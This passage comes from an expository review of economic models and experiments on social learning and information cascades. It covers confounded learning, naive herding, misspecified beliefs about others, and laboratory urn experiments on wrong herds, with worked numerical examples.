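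An exactly even prior would be a coincidence, so it matters whether populations that start near it drift towards it or away. Suppose the public odds on L are 1.1. Farmers are now a little more likely to have used method L, so a good harvest raises the odds to 1.20, but a bad one lowers them to 0.99, almost exactly even. Close to the even belief, a good harvest multiplies the gap between l and 1 by 1.89, and a bad one multiplies it by -0.14. The minus sign means that the odds cross to the other side. In a typical long run, the size of the gap changes by a factor of

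1.89^0.5625 × 0.14^0.4375 = 0.61

per harvest. The confounding belief is therefore stable, and populations that come close can get stuck there.

When private beliefs all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a good harvest multiplies the gap between the public belief and even odds by 3.4, and a bad one multiplies it by -1.6. Both results move the public belief further from even odds, so it cannot converge there.

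The difference comes from how closely farmers follow public opinion. When the odds on L rise from 1 to 1.1, the share using method L rises by about 12 percentage points with the weaker signals and by only 5 with the stronger ones. So with the weaker signals, a slight lean in public opinion makes it much easier to guess which method a farmer used, and harvests become informative again. In this example, the confounding belief becomes stable once private beliefs range more widely than about 0.3 to 0.7.

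| Range of private beliefs | Right choices at an even public belief | When people see results | Chance of a wrong herd when people see choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 55% | Learning succeeds from nearly all priors | 40% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 62.5% | Learning can stop at the even belief | 25% |
| 0 to 1 | 75% | Learning can stop at the even belief | None |

The last column assumes an even prior and the same signals. Unbounded signals, in the last row, guarantee that people learn the truth from choices, but not from results. The weakest signals guarantee that people learn the truth from results, but not from choices.

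### What "generically" and "robustly" mean

Danenberg and Wolitzky say that learning "generically succeeds" if it succeeds from every prior outside a meagre set. A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every interval contains a smaller interval with no points of the set in it. A meagre set cannot contain a whole interval of priors. The set of rational numbers is meagre, for example, so learning could fail from every rational prior and still generically succeed.

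When private beliefs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, an even prior is one exception, because learning never starts. Another is a prior of exactly 75 percent on L. Everyone then uses method L, and if the first harvest fails, the odds on L drop from 3 to exactly 1 and learning stops. With a slightly different prior, that failure would not leave the belief exactly even.

Learning fails if, in at least one state, people have a positive probability of never approaching the payoff they would get if they knew the state. It fails robustly if it fails throughout some interval of priors. Some populations may still learn the truth from those priors, and learning may succeed from other priors.

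The martingale property limits how often the farmers get stuck. If the soil is of type H and the prior assigns H a probability of 80 percent, l starts at 0.25, so at most a quarter of populations can end at l = 1. But as the prior approaches a stable confounding belief, the probability of getting stuck there tends to 1.

### When more illness suggests a milder disease

For the vaccination case, Danenberg and Wolitzky use an example in which unvaccinated children fall ill with probability 0.9 if the disease is highly infectious and 0.8 if it is mild. For vaccinated children, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Let η be the probability that a parent vaccinates in state H, and λ the probability in state L. The illness rates are equal when

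0.9 - 0.7η = 0.8 - 0.7λ, or η - λ = 1/7.

For illness to be equally common in both states, parents must vaccinate about 14 percentage points more often when the disease is highly infectious (state H). If their signals are too weak to produce this difference, illness is always more common in state H, and learning succeeds from every prior. In this example, signals are too weak when private beliefs span a narrower range than 0.36 to 0.64.

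With private beliefs between 0.25 and 0.75, the illness rates in the two states are equal when the public belief in H is 0.34 or 0.66. Between these two values, more illness is evidence that the disease is mild. At a public belief of 0.5, for example, 46 percent of children fall ill if the disease is highly infectious and 54 percent if it is mild, because fewer parents vaccinate when the disease is mild. Outside this range, parents' choices depend less on the true state, so more illness again suggests a highly infectious disease.

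Both confounding beliefs are stable, and the public belief can never cross either of them, because higher odds before a result always lead to higher odds after that same result. The martingale property then gives the probability of each long-run outcome:

| Prior belief in H | If the disease is highly infectious | If the disease is mild |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Learns the truth 78%, stuck at 0.66 22% | Stuck at 0.66 100% |
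| 0.5 | Stuck at 0.66 66%, stuck at 0.34 34% | Stuck at 0.66 34%, stuck at 0.34 66% |
| 0.1 | Stuck at 0.34 100% | Learns the truth 78%, stuck at 0.34 22% |

Starting from an even prior, no population ever learns the truth. In the long run, 68 percent of parents choose correctly on average, compared with 62.5 percent if they used only their own signals. A public belief that leans the wrong way can do a lot of harm. If the disease is highly infectious but the public belief stops at 0.34, only 24 percent of parents vaccinate.

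### How better private signals can lower payoffs

Danenberg and Wolitzky prove that the same pattern holds well beyond these examples. Under either form of confounding and mild conditions on the signals, learning generically succeeds when private signals are noisy enough and robustly fails when they are precise enough. Without private signals, anyone who has seen the earlier results can work out what each person chose, and so can treat each result as evidence about a known action. Precise private signals make those choices harder to predict.

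People who see only others' results learn more when choices depend less on private signals. This reverses the usual reason for having some people choose without seeing others, which is to make their choices depend more on their private signals.

Better signals still help the person who receives them, so overall payoffs can fall and then rise as signals improve. Among the farmers, nearly everyone eventually chooses correctly when private beliefs range less widely than 0.3 to 0.7, apart from the exceptional priors. When the range is slightly wider than that, a population with a nearly even prior is likely to get stuck with only 60 percent choosing correctly. That share rises as signals improve, reaching 75 percent when private beliefs range from 0 to 1.

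The share of farmers who choose correctly can come much closer to 100 percent with other signals. Suppose each farmer's signal is 0 in state L or 1 in state H, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The even belief is still stable, so learning formally fails, but about 98 percent of farmers choose correctly at that belief. Signals are most harmful when they are good enough to make choices unpredictable but too weak to replace learning from others.

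Danenberg and Wolitzky suggest that a shift from shared public information to personal news feeds could have this effect. If all parents hear the same health advice, each can estimate how many others vaccinate and interpret the illness rate accordingly. The illness rate is harder to interpret when each parent has a different source. They do not test this prediction of the model with data.

Confounding also depends on there being only two outcomes. With three or more, it happens only by coincidence, just as it does when people use three or more actions. So farmers who compare harvest sizes, not just success or failure, would usually escape exact confounding. But more detail does not always help. If the state and the action affect only whether a child catches measles, the child's symptoms add no information about the state. Learning also succeeds for almost all outcome probabilities when the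 number of possible signals is finite.

### Why informative signals help in a large population

Wolitzky (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion about private signals in *Learning from Others' Outcomes*. In the model, a continuum of people arrive over time and choose between a familiar technology, whose success rate they know, and a new one. Each person sees the results of a random sample of earlier people.

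One example concerns farmers who can halve their use of fertilizer. With the usual amount, a crop fails 10 percent of the time. With half as much, it fails 20 percent of the time if the soil suits the change and 30 percent otherwise. The saving justifies a failure rate of 20 percent but not 30, and the prior favours using less. Let x1 be the share who use less on suitable soil, and x0 the share on unsuitable soil. Failures are equally common in both states when

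0.1 + 0.1 × x1 = 0.1 + 0.2 × x0, or x1 = 2 × x0.

If everyone starts by using less fertilizer, more failures suggest that the soil is unsuitable for using less. But if everyone chose correctly, 20 percent of crops would fail on suitable soil and only 10 percent on unsuitable soil, so more failures would suggest that the soil is suitable. To move from the first situation to the second, the population would have to cross the line x1 = 2 × x0. Near that line, samples carry almost no information about the soil, so newcomers follow the prior and use less fertilizer, which pushes the population back toward where it started.

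The population therefore never crosses the line, however many results each farmer sees. Even in the best case, when everyone on suitable soil uses less, half of those on unsuitable soil also use less and are worse off for it. A new technology that may raise the success rate avoids this problem, because a success is evidence in its favor both at the start and when everyone chooses correctly. People adopt it correctly once samples are large and enough time has passed.

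Private information can keep the population from being trapped if it is accurate enough. Suppose each farmer first runs a test that leads 80 percent to use less on suitable soil and 30 percent on unsuitable soil. The failure rate is then 18 percent on suitable soil and 16 percent on unsuitable soil, so more failures are evidence for using less, and large samples lead the population to the right choice. If the test leads only 60 percent to use less on suitable soil and 40 percent on unsuitable soil, the failure rates are 16 and 18 percent, and the population remains trapped. Wolitzky adds that publishing the share of farmers who use less would also solve the problem, because this share still differs between the two soils.

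The two models differ in what people know about the choices behind the results. When people choose one at a time and everyone sees the full, ordered list of results, people can predict each other's choices if there are no private signals, an advantage they lose when signals are informative. When people see random samples, they can't work out what each neighbour chose even without private signals, because their neighbours may have acted on different samples. Informative signals then help by bringing the initial choices closer to the right ones.

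Danenberg and Wolitzky leave open what happens when people choose one at a time but see only some results, or see them out of order. In these cases, the public odds are no longer a martingale, and people who never saw an earlier person's choice cannot copy it to guarantee that they are at least as accurate.

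## Can a population become certain of the false state?

Bayesians who know how often others take each action in each state become certain of the false state with probability zero, because the public odds l are a martingale when H is true. People who are wrong about these frequencies may become certain of the false state or never settle on any belief, although some mistakes help them learn.

### Where the martingale argument breaks

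Write Pr for the true probabilities of an action and Pr' for the ones people believe in. Actions occur with probability Pr, but people update with Pr', so when H is true the expected next value of the public odds is

E[l(n+1) | l(n), H] = l(n) × Σ Pr(a | H) × Pr'(a | L) / Pr'(a | H).

Suppose the true state is H and the false state is L. After seeing an action a, people multiply their odds of L against H by Pr(a | L) / Pr(a | H), using the probabilities they believe. To find the expected value of this factor, multiply it by the true probability of a in state H and sum over all actions. If people are right about how others choose, the true Pr(a | H) cancels the denominator and the sum is 1. The expected odds then stay constant, so with probability 1 the odds do not grow to infinity and the population does not become certain of L. If people are wrong, the true Pr(a | H) no longer cancels the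 denominator, and the sum can be above 1 at every step. This argument then no longer rules out certainty of L.

In the restaurant example, once the first diner has gone to A, later choices carry no evidence. Suppose that diners overlook this and assume each choice reflects only the chooser's own signal. They think a choice of A has probability 0.6 if A is better and 0.4 if B is, so each choice of A multiplies l by 1.5. After ten diners have chosen A, l is 60 and the public weight on A is 98 percent, whereas correct Bayesians would have stayed at 61 percent.

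In this example the mistake changes nobody's choice. When B is better, a wrong herd still forms with probability 0.53, and 61 percent of all crowds at A are still right. But the people in those crowds are now almost certain that A is better, so their confidence no longer matches how often they are right.

### Naive imitation

*Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studies naive people, who understand that earlier choices reflect private signals but neglect that the earlier choosers were also learning from the people ahead of them. Eyster and Rabin interpret this mistake as limited attention rather than an active belief that others cannot learn.

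The mistake does most damage where correct Bayesians would learn everything, as when people name their own probability of H and so reveal every signal. A correct Bayesian then needs to look only at the last number. Let x(n) be the log-odds of H from the nth person's signal alone, ln(p/(1 - p)), and let A(n) be the log-odds of the number she names. A naive person adds up all the earlier answers as if each were a separate signal:

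- A(1) = x(1)
- A(2) = A(1) + x(2) = x(1) + x(2)
- A(3) = A(1) + A(2) + x(3) = 2x(1) + x(2) + x(3)
- A(4) = A(1) + A(2) + A(3) + x(4) = 4x(1) + 2x(2) + x(3) + x(4)

The fourth person counts the first signal four times, once from the first answer, once from the second and twice from the third. From then on, the weight of every past signal doubles with each new person, so the first signal always counts for as much as all the others put together.

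Suppose H is true, the first signal favours L by 3 to 1, and every later signal favours H by 1.5 to 1. The answers are as follows:

| Place in line | Probability of H named by naive people | Probability of H named by correct Bayesians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 43% |
| 4 | 6% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 63% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 93% |

No number of later signals of this strength can correct the error. The tenth naive person puts the odds on L at 2^256 to 1, although nine of the ten signals favour H.

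To find where a naive population ends up, divide A(n) by 2^(n - 1). The result converges to

V = x(1)/2 + x(2)/4 + x(3)/8 + ...

People become certain of H if V is positive and of L if V is negative. They could remain undecided only if V = 0. *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) found that the original proof had not fully excluded this case, because a sequence of non-zero numbers can still converge to zero. The correction uses the fact that x(1) varies continuously and is independent of the later signals, so the probability that it exactly cancels them is zero.

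For normal signals with the same variance in both states, V is exactly as reliable as the sum of three signals. An endless line of naive people are therefore right no more often than three people who pool their signals, yet they become certain of their answer. If each signal alone is right 75 percent of the time, 12 percent of populations become certain of the false state. If each is right 60 percent of the time, 33 percent do. Eyster and Rabin find 11 percent in simulations of their main example and note that examples with 49 percent are easy to construct.

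Watching others never makes correct Bayesians worse off on average, but it can harm naive people. In one variant, three naive people take turns forever, and each gets a new signal at every turn. Each would learn the truth from her own signals alone, but she may become certain of the false state by watching the other two.

Hiding most of the history does not necessarily prevent wrong herds. A naive person who sees only the last answer makes no error, since a correct Bayesian would also treat it as a single signal. But an earlier version of the paper, *Naive Herding*, reports wrong herds when people see at most two previous answers. If they see the last two, the weight on early signals eventually grows by about 62 percent per person instead of doubling, and the first few signals can still decide the outcome. By contrast, in a 2013 model by Guarino and Jehiel, people reason coarsely about others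 and the excess weight on early signals grows only linearly, so later signals eventually overcome it.

### Unlearning what an earlier generation knew

With more than two states, naive people can end up with false beliefs even if the early signals are not misleading. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2015), in *Naive Social Learning, Mislearning, and Unlearning*, study large generations that each see only the previous generation's choices. One example has two projects with independent returns.

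Suppose project A can return 5 or 1, project B can return 3 or 0, and the true returns are 5 and 3. Suppose also that people who use only their own signals choose A 80 percent of the time if its advantage is 5, 65 percent if it is 2, 60 percent if it is 1, and 35 percent if A returns 2 less than B. In the first generation, 65 percent choose A. The second generation correctly infers both returns from this, so everyone in it chooses A. The third generation mistakes this unanimous choice for independent judgements. Of the four rates, 80 percent is the closest to unanimity, and it occurs when A returns 5 and B returns 0, so the third generation and all later ones become certain that B returns nothing.

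These investors are certain of a false state, but they aren't in a wrong herd, because A is the better project. Their error becomes costly if they also decide how much to invest. In other examples, the error produces a wrong herd. Suppose desperate patients all choose the least bad of many useless treatments. Naive observers think so many people probably wouldn't have chosen the same treatment independently unless it worked, so even patients who would do better without treatment adopt it.

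### Misjudging how many people follow others

Naive imitators think that nobody else learns from earlier choices. *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification* (Bohren, 2014) studies milder mistakes, as well as mistakes in the opposite direction. A fraction f of people are informed, meaning they see all earlier choices as well as their own signals. The rest use only their own signals. Informed people know that both kinds exist, but think the informed fraction is f'. They never find out what any earlier person saw, so they can't check f' directly.

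There are two thresholds, one below the true f and one above it:

- If f' is below the lower threshold, informed people become certain of one state, and each state has a positive probability of being the one.
- If f' is between the thresholds, they become certain of the true state.
- If f' is above the upper threshold, their beliefs never settle.

For an example, let f be 80 percent and let people who use only their own signals be right 70 percent of the time in either state. Once informed people are nearly certain of the true state, all of them choose the right action, and so do 70 percent of the others. The right action therefore gets 80 + 14 = 94 percent of choices. If informed people are nearly certain of the false state, the wrong action gets 80 + 6 = 86 percent. They compare what they observe with what they would expect in each case:

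| Fraction f' they think is informed | Expected support for a herd that is right | Expected support for a herd that is wrong | Which herds can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 65% | Both |
| 80% (correct) | 94% | 86% | Only right ones |
| 95% | 98.5% | 96.5% | Neither |

In the first row, people mistake too many followers for independent judges. The wrong action has 86 percent support, close to the 85 percent they would expect if it were right, so each new batch of choices makes them more confident in it. In the last row, people expect almost everyone to follow the crowd, so even 94 percent support for the right action seems too low, and informed people take the dissent as a sign that the herd is wrong. As they lose confidence, they start using their own signals again, and any new herd that forms breaks down in the same way.

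In this example the thresholds are about 71 and 87 percent, so informed people can misjudge f by several percentage points and still learn the truth. The lower threshold is zero if f itself is below about 29 percent. In that case most of the population would choose the right action even if every informed person chose the wrong one, so even people who take every choice at face value eventually learn the truth.

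### When small errors do no lasting harm

Bohren and Hauser (2017), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, a paper they revised until 2021, turn this comparison into a general test. It covers errors about how to read one's own signal, what others want, and how others reason. When H is true and all learners make the same error, the test depends on the average change in ln l:

D = Σ Pr(a | H) × ln[Pr'(a | L) / Pr'(a | H)].

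D is positive if the actual frequencies of actions are closer to what people expect in state L than to what they expect in state H, with Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of closeness. It is enough to calculate D at the two extremes of belief. Correct learning has positive probability if D is negative when people are certain of H, and fully incorrect learning does if D is positive when they are certain of L. If neither holds, beliefs never settle. (The test leaves open the borderline case D = 0.)

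People who make different errors may become certain of different states. Bohren and Hauser give an example with people who use only their own signals, naive imitators, and a third group who think almost everyone else is a naive imitator. The third group goes against the majority to correct for the imitators' overreaction. The two groups who watch others never reach lasting agreement. If most people use only their own signals, the naive imitators learn the truth, while the more sophisticated third group becomes certain of the false state.

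Bohren and Hauser also prove that sufficiently small errors don't prevent learning. Their proof requires one action to be more common in state H than in state L, and another to be more common in L, whatever people currently believe. The presence of people who use only their own signals guarantees this, as would a public source that never stops supplying evidence. Then, if H is true and people have correct beliefs about others, D is strictly negative at both extremes. A small enough error changes D only slightly, so D stays negative.

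Quite large errors can also be harmless. In one example, a tenth of people use only their own signals, half of the population slants every signal towards the false state, and nobody allows for the slant. Learning still succeeds if the people who slant their signals take a neutral one to mean that the false state is 70 percent likely.

### When slight errors about tastes ruin learning

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion in another setting. The state can be any number in an interval, and people differ in their tastes. Each person in a large population receives one private signal at the start, then repeatedly chooses between two actions and, in each period, sees the action of one person met at random. If people know how tastes vary in the population, they learn the true state. But for any state, some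 arbitrarily small error about tastes makes everyone certain of that state, whatever the true one is.

Suppose the state is the quality of a product, between 0 and 1. If everyone were certain that quality is x, 25 + 50x percent of people would buy it. People think the figure is 24 + 52x percent, because they slightly underestimate how much tastes vary. Their estimate is never off by more than one percentage point.

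Frick and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simplified model in which people see the exact share of buyers in each period. Suppose the true quality is 0.9 and people have inferred this correctly from early purchases. Then 70 percent buy, but people expected 70.8 percent. They account for the shortfall by lowering their estimate of quality to 0.885. That reduces purchases to 69.2 percent, again less than they expected, and the estimate keeps falling until it reaches 0.5, where the expected and actual shares are equal. If quality is 0.1, purchases are slightly higher than expected, and the estimate rises to 0.5. With a smaller error, the estimate would still reach 0.5, but more slowly.

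Other errors bring the estimate to different values. If people underestimate the share of buyers by one percentage point at every quality level, perhaps because they overlook some paid promoters, their estimate of quality rises by 0.02 each period until it reaches the maximum.

The estimate can drift like this because people's choices come to depend only on their tastes and beliefs, which the true quality no longer affects. This is the main difference from Bohren and Hauser's setting, where some people's choices always depend on the truth. Suppose a tenth of the population uses only its own signals, and would buy 20 percentage points more often at quality 1 than at quality 0. If the others know this and misjudge only one another's tastes, the population's estimate settles at 0.71 instead of 0.5 when the true quality is 0.9. If the error about tastes is a tenth as large, the estimate settles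 at 0.87. With the original error but only one such person in a hundred, it settles at 0.54. So the formal guarantee for small errors may be of little practical use if independent evidence is scarce.

The number of states also matters. If quality can take only 21 evenly spaced values, the discrepancies in this example are too small to make a neighbouring value fit better, and the estimate never moves from 0.9. With 101 values, it drifts to within about 0.13 of the middle. Frick and colleagues prove that with any finite set of states, people still learn the true state if the error in their model is small enough, but that the tolerable error shrinks to zero as the set grows. But this result depends on people meeting at random. When everyone sees all earlier choices, slight errors can ruin learning even with finitely many states, unless someone keeps supplying independent evidence.

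Adding people who know the true distribution of tastes helps only if they also know exactly how many others are mistaken about it. Then they learn the truth, and their choices keep everyone else's beliefs close to it if the others' error is small. If they misjudge that number even slightly, the whole population can again become certain of an arbitrary state.

### Underrating other people's signals

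People may also misjudge how good others' signals are. In Arieli and colleagues' model, signals can be arbitrarily strong. The exponent k describes how rare very strong signals actually are, and k' is the value people assume for everyone else. People whose k' is above k underrate others' signals, which Arieli and colleagues call condescension.

The nth person leaves a wrong herd with a probability of about 1/n^(k/k'), and the herd can last for ever only if these chances have a finite sum. The same test applies to a right herd, but there only a misleading signal can make someone leave. A misleading signal that leaves a probability of only x on the truth is rarer, by a factor of about x, than an equally strong signal for the truth. The chance of leaving is therefore smaller, at about 1/n^((k+1)/k'). For k = 1, as with uniform private beliefs, this gives:

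| Assumed exponent k' | Chance of leaving a wrong herd | Chance of leaving a right herd | Which herds can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (overrates others) | 1/n² | 1/n⁴ | Both |
| 1 (correct) | 1/n | 1/n² | Only right ones |
| 1.5 (mildly condescending) | 1/n^0.67 | 1/n^1.33 | Only right ones |
| 2 (too condescending) | 1/n^0.5 | 1/n | Neither |

Mild condescension keeps the expected number of mistakes finite because it bounds both the expected number of wrong runs and the expected length of each one. The number of runs is bounded because every correct herd has at least a fixed positive chance of lasting forever. If people are too condescending, the expected wait for the first correct choice is still finite, but both actions keep recurring forever. If people overrate others, those in a lasting wrong herd approach certainty of the false state, even though strong contrary signals keep arriving.

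In Bohren's model, correct beliefs about others lie well inside the range where learning succeeds, but here they lie at its edge because nobody keeps choosing independently of the crowd. Overrating others even slightly therefore makes a permanent wrong herd possible. When the error is slight, the probability of such a herd is tiny because the chances of leaving the herd still add up to a large number.

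### Enough weight and full weight

Among correct Bayesians with limited signals, the probability assigned to the false state stops rising near the level needed for a wrong herd, so one newspaper review can end the herd at A even after ninety diners have gone there. Naive diners make the same choices before the review, but they count those ninety choices as ninety signals for A. It would therefore take ninety such reviews to make the next diner with a signal for B go to B.

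A population can approach full weight on the false state but never reaches it after finitely many choices. In practice, the cases differ in how fast the evidence needed to reverse the herd grows. In the restaurant example, it grows by one review per diner. When naive people name their probabilities, it roughly doubles with each person. In Bohren's example with f' at 50 percent, every hundred people who join a wrong herd add, on average, as much false confidence as thirteen public reports could remove, if each report is right 70 percent of the time. Bohren therefore recommends releasing public information early and often when people mistake too many followers for independent judges. In the same model, the timing doesn't affect what correct Bayesians eventually learn.

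## Do wrong herds form and last in experiments?

Wrong herds form in the laboratory, but they seldom last when private signals are weak. Experimenters know the state and every signal, so they can tell a wrong herd from a right one and see which participants went against their own signals. Researchers outside the laboratory can usually do neither.

### The first urn experiment

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Anderson and Holt turned the binary-signal model into a game with two urns. Each subject privately saw one ball from an urn she could not identify. She then publicly predicted which urn it came from, knowing what earlier subjects had predicted, and earned money if she was right. Cascades formed in most periods where the early predictions made them possible.

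*Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) compares much longer sequences with an earlier set of 45, in which six people chose in turn and signals were right two thirds of the time. By the paper's count, a herd formed and lasted to the sixth person in 64 percent of the 45 sequences, and in 27 percent at least one herd formed and then broke. Subjects left the herd more than a quarter of the time when their signal went against it, and nearly 5 percent of the time when their signal agreed with it.

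In the binary-signal model, 20 to 29 percent of cascades are wrong with signals of this accuracy, depending on what people do when they are indifferent. But six people are too few to show whether a wrong herd lasts, because a herd can start with the third person at the earliest and so has at most four members.

### What happens in longer sequences

Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 students at Caltech and UCLA. Signals were right either five ninths or two thirds of the time. Subjects saw every earlier guess, and earned a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. The researchers counted a cascade from the point where one urn led by two guesses. This definition depends only on what people chose, so the counts are of herds.

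The standard model predicts that nearly every sequence of 20 contains a herd and that no herd breaks. The table gives the percentage of sequences in which a herd had formed and was still unbroken after a given number of choices. It also includes a 2001 experiment by Hung and Plott, with 89 sequences of ten people.

| Choices so far | Anderson and Holt, signals right 2/3 of the time | Hung and Plott, 2/3 | Goeree and colleagues, 2/3 (sequences of 40) | Goeree and colleagues, 5/9 (sequences of 40) |
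|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64% | 70% | 53% | 36% |
| 10 | | 62% | 42% | 14% |
| 20 | | | 32% | 2% |
| 40 | | | 13% | 0% |

The early experiments therefore made herds look more durable than they were. Even 20 choices can be too few to show whether a herd will last. In the fourth column, more than half of the herds still intact after 20 choices broke before the fortieth choice.

A wrong herd can last for a whole sequence, but this happened far less often than the standard model predicts. Only 25 of the 322 sequences had a herd that lasted to the end. In two sequences, everyone chose the wrong urn. If nobody had ever left a herd, that would have happened in about 62 sequences. This estimate takes into account that subjects who should have been indifferent followed their own signals 85 percent of the time.

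Wrong herds were also shorter than right ones in every treatment. With the more accurate signals and 40 people, right herds lasted 8.3 choices on average and wrong ones 5.5. With the weaker signals, both kinds lasted only about two choices.

In the paper's experiments, when a wrong herd broke and another formed, the new herd was right only about 21 percent of the time. In the other 79 percent of cases, people went back to the same wrong urn. Right herds were more robust, since fewer than 6 percent of those that broke gave way to a wrong one. Sequences therefore moved towards the truth on balance, though often only after several wrong herds in a row.

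### Why dissent carries information

Random mistakes alone would not produce this movement towards the truth, and 84 percent of the people who broke a herd had a signal against it.

Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern with a model called quantal response equilibrium. People in it make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and everyone allows for this when interpreting choices. Someone who gives urn A a probability π chooses it with probability

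1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 - 2π))).

A participant chooses at random when λ = 0 and almost always makes the best choice when λ is large. The model used by Goeree and colleagues also allows people to count their own signal as if it were α signals. They estimate λ = 4.23 and α = 2.46 from all the sequences.

Suppose signals are right two thirds of the time and the public belief in urn A is 80 percent. A correct Bayesian with a signal for B still gives A a probability of 67 percent, so she joins the herd and chooses A. Under the fitted model, she gives A a probability of only 42 percent and chooses B about 66 percent of the time. Someone with a signal for A chooses B only 2 percent of the time. The chance that the next person dissents is then 23 percent if the herd is right and 45 percent if it is wrong, so one dissent lowers the public belief in A from 80 to 68 percent.

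Actions in this model always carry some information, so people become certain of the truth in the long run even though their signals have limited strength. A sequence of 40 is too short to confirm that prediction. Goeree and colleagues also calculated subjects' beliefs from their choices and the fitted model instead of asking for them, which they concede makes the beliefs a weak test of whether better signals speed up learning. The choices are firmer evidence that learning continued, because subjects with misleading signals chose correctly more often later in the sequence. That would not happen if learning had stopped after the first few people.

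### Choosing before seeing the signal

*Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Kariv, 2004) presents an experiment that shows whether a herd is also a cascade. *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning* (Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, 2010) uses the same method and describes it in detail.

Eight subjects each receive a random number between -10 and 10. Action A pays if the sum of all eight numbers is positive, and B pays if it is negative. Before seeing her own number, each subject names a cutoff. The computer then chooses A for her if her number is above the cutoff and B if it is below.

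A participant with a cutoff of -10 chooses A whatever her number is, so she is in a cascade. With a cutoff of -8, she is not in a cascade, because she still has a 10 percent chance of choosing B.

If players apply Bayes' rule correctly and see all earlier choices, this game works like Gale's investment model. As a herd on A grows, the best cutoff approaches -10 but never reaches it, so no cascade starts.

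In the 2010 experiment, each subject learned only what the person just ahead of her had done or advised. Advice should be as informative as actions, because the best advice a subject can give is to do what she just did. Yet subjects followed advice more readily than they copied actions, and they earned more when they received advice. The difference remained when Çelen and colleagues compared these subjects with others who saw their own number before choosing. Reluctance to copy a choice therefore does not mean that people distrust everything others know.

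### How much evidence people demand

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments to measure this reluctance. The sample contains 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to a passage from the article that Hanson quotes in *The Wisdom Of Others*. For each combination of earlier choices and private signal, Weizsäcker estimated how often people would have been right to go against their own signal.

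A correct Bayesian goes against her signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right, but the average participant did so only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, participants made the wrong choice most of the time. They earned 53 percent of the possible payoff, hardly more than they would have earned by tossing a coin.

In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argue that these figures exaggerate the bias. Weizsäcker's estimates depended on how often signals happened to be right in each situation, whereas participants knew only how accurate signals were by design. If misleading signals were unusually common in some situation, the estimate would count participants as mistaken for not allowing for this, even though they could not have known it.

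To test Weizsäcker's method, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated how players would behave if they interpreted others correctly and made few mistakes. Such players would go against their own signals only 61 percent of the time when the method implied they should. When the estimates used the true accuracy of the signals, the figure was 88 percent.

They then applied the corrected method to a slightly different collection of 30,683 real decisions. Participants went against their own signals once the odds that those signals were wrong reached about 1.6 to 1. When it was best to follow others, participants did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Weizsäcker's analysis. They still did better when it was best to follow their own signals, which they did 92 percent of the time.

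The bias also seems to cost participants less money. When they should have followed others, they earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have brought them. This figure can't be compared directly with Weizsäcker's 53 percent, because even the best choice is sometimes wrong and so earns less than the full prize. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also report that one large experiment, with almost 20,000 observations, found hardly any bias. It is therefore uncertain how strongly people overuse their own signals, though the pooled data show some overuse under either method.

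### What this does to wrong herds

People who demand more evidence before following others create fewer wrong herds, because they reveal more signals first. Suppose everyone follows her own signal until the odds against it are above 2 to 1, and everybody knows this. From an even prior, the effect depends on how accurate signals are:

| Accuracy of signals | Odds that a crowd two choices ahead is right, after one contrary signal | Lead needed before people follow | Share of herds that are wrong (correct Bayesians in brackets) | Unbroken herds that Goeree and colleagues observed |
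|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 1.25 to 1 | 5 | 25% (39%) | 5 of 172 |
| 2/3 | 2 to 1 | 3 | 11% (20%) | 20 of 150 |
| 3/4 | 3 to 1 | 2 | 10% (10%) | 28 of 30 |

The last column comes from actual sequences of 20 or 40 people, and the other columns are calculated. Real subjects are less consistent than this rule, but it helps explain why herds were so fragile with weak signals and so durable with strong ones. When signals are right three quarters of the time, a lead of two is enough even for someone who demands odds of 2 to 1.

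The bottom row is weak evidence because it comes from a single extra session with sequences of 20. Still, it limits what one can conclude from the collapse of herds in the other treatments. Laboratory herds are not always short-lived, and a population with fairly accurate signals may stay in one however long the experiment runs.

Some people may follow their own signals to help those who choose later. *Altruistic Observational Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2016) tested this with two parallel sequences, where later participants could learn from the choices in only one. If the gain from following the herd was moderately small, people went against their own signals significantly less often when later participants could see their choices, which reduces the herd externality.

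Hanson suggests that people also avoid copying others because it makes them look unsure of their own judgement. That motive may matter in an office, but it explains less in experiments such as Çelen and colleagues', where subjects chose anonymously.

Most of these subjects were students, who might not behave like people with more experience. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, therefore ran an experiment with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, these traders also followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

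### When people choose more than once

*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large experiment, which tested whether imitation helps people who can revise their choices. The 606 subjects came from two American universities, and most played in groups of eight. Subjects guessed the colour of an urn in each of 20 rounds and, after every guess, received a new signal that was right 60 percent of the time.

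In one treatment, subjects saw everyone's signals. In another, they also saw everyone's past guesses, which added no information about the urn. Subjects guessed correctly more often when they saw the guesses, although a correct Bayesian would do equally well in both treatments and naive imitators might do worse in the second by counting the same evidence twice. Subjects relied on the guesses mainly when the signals they had seen were almost evenly split between the colours, which made the evidence harder to judge.

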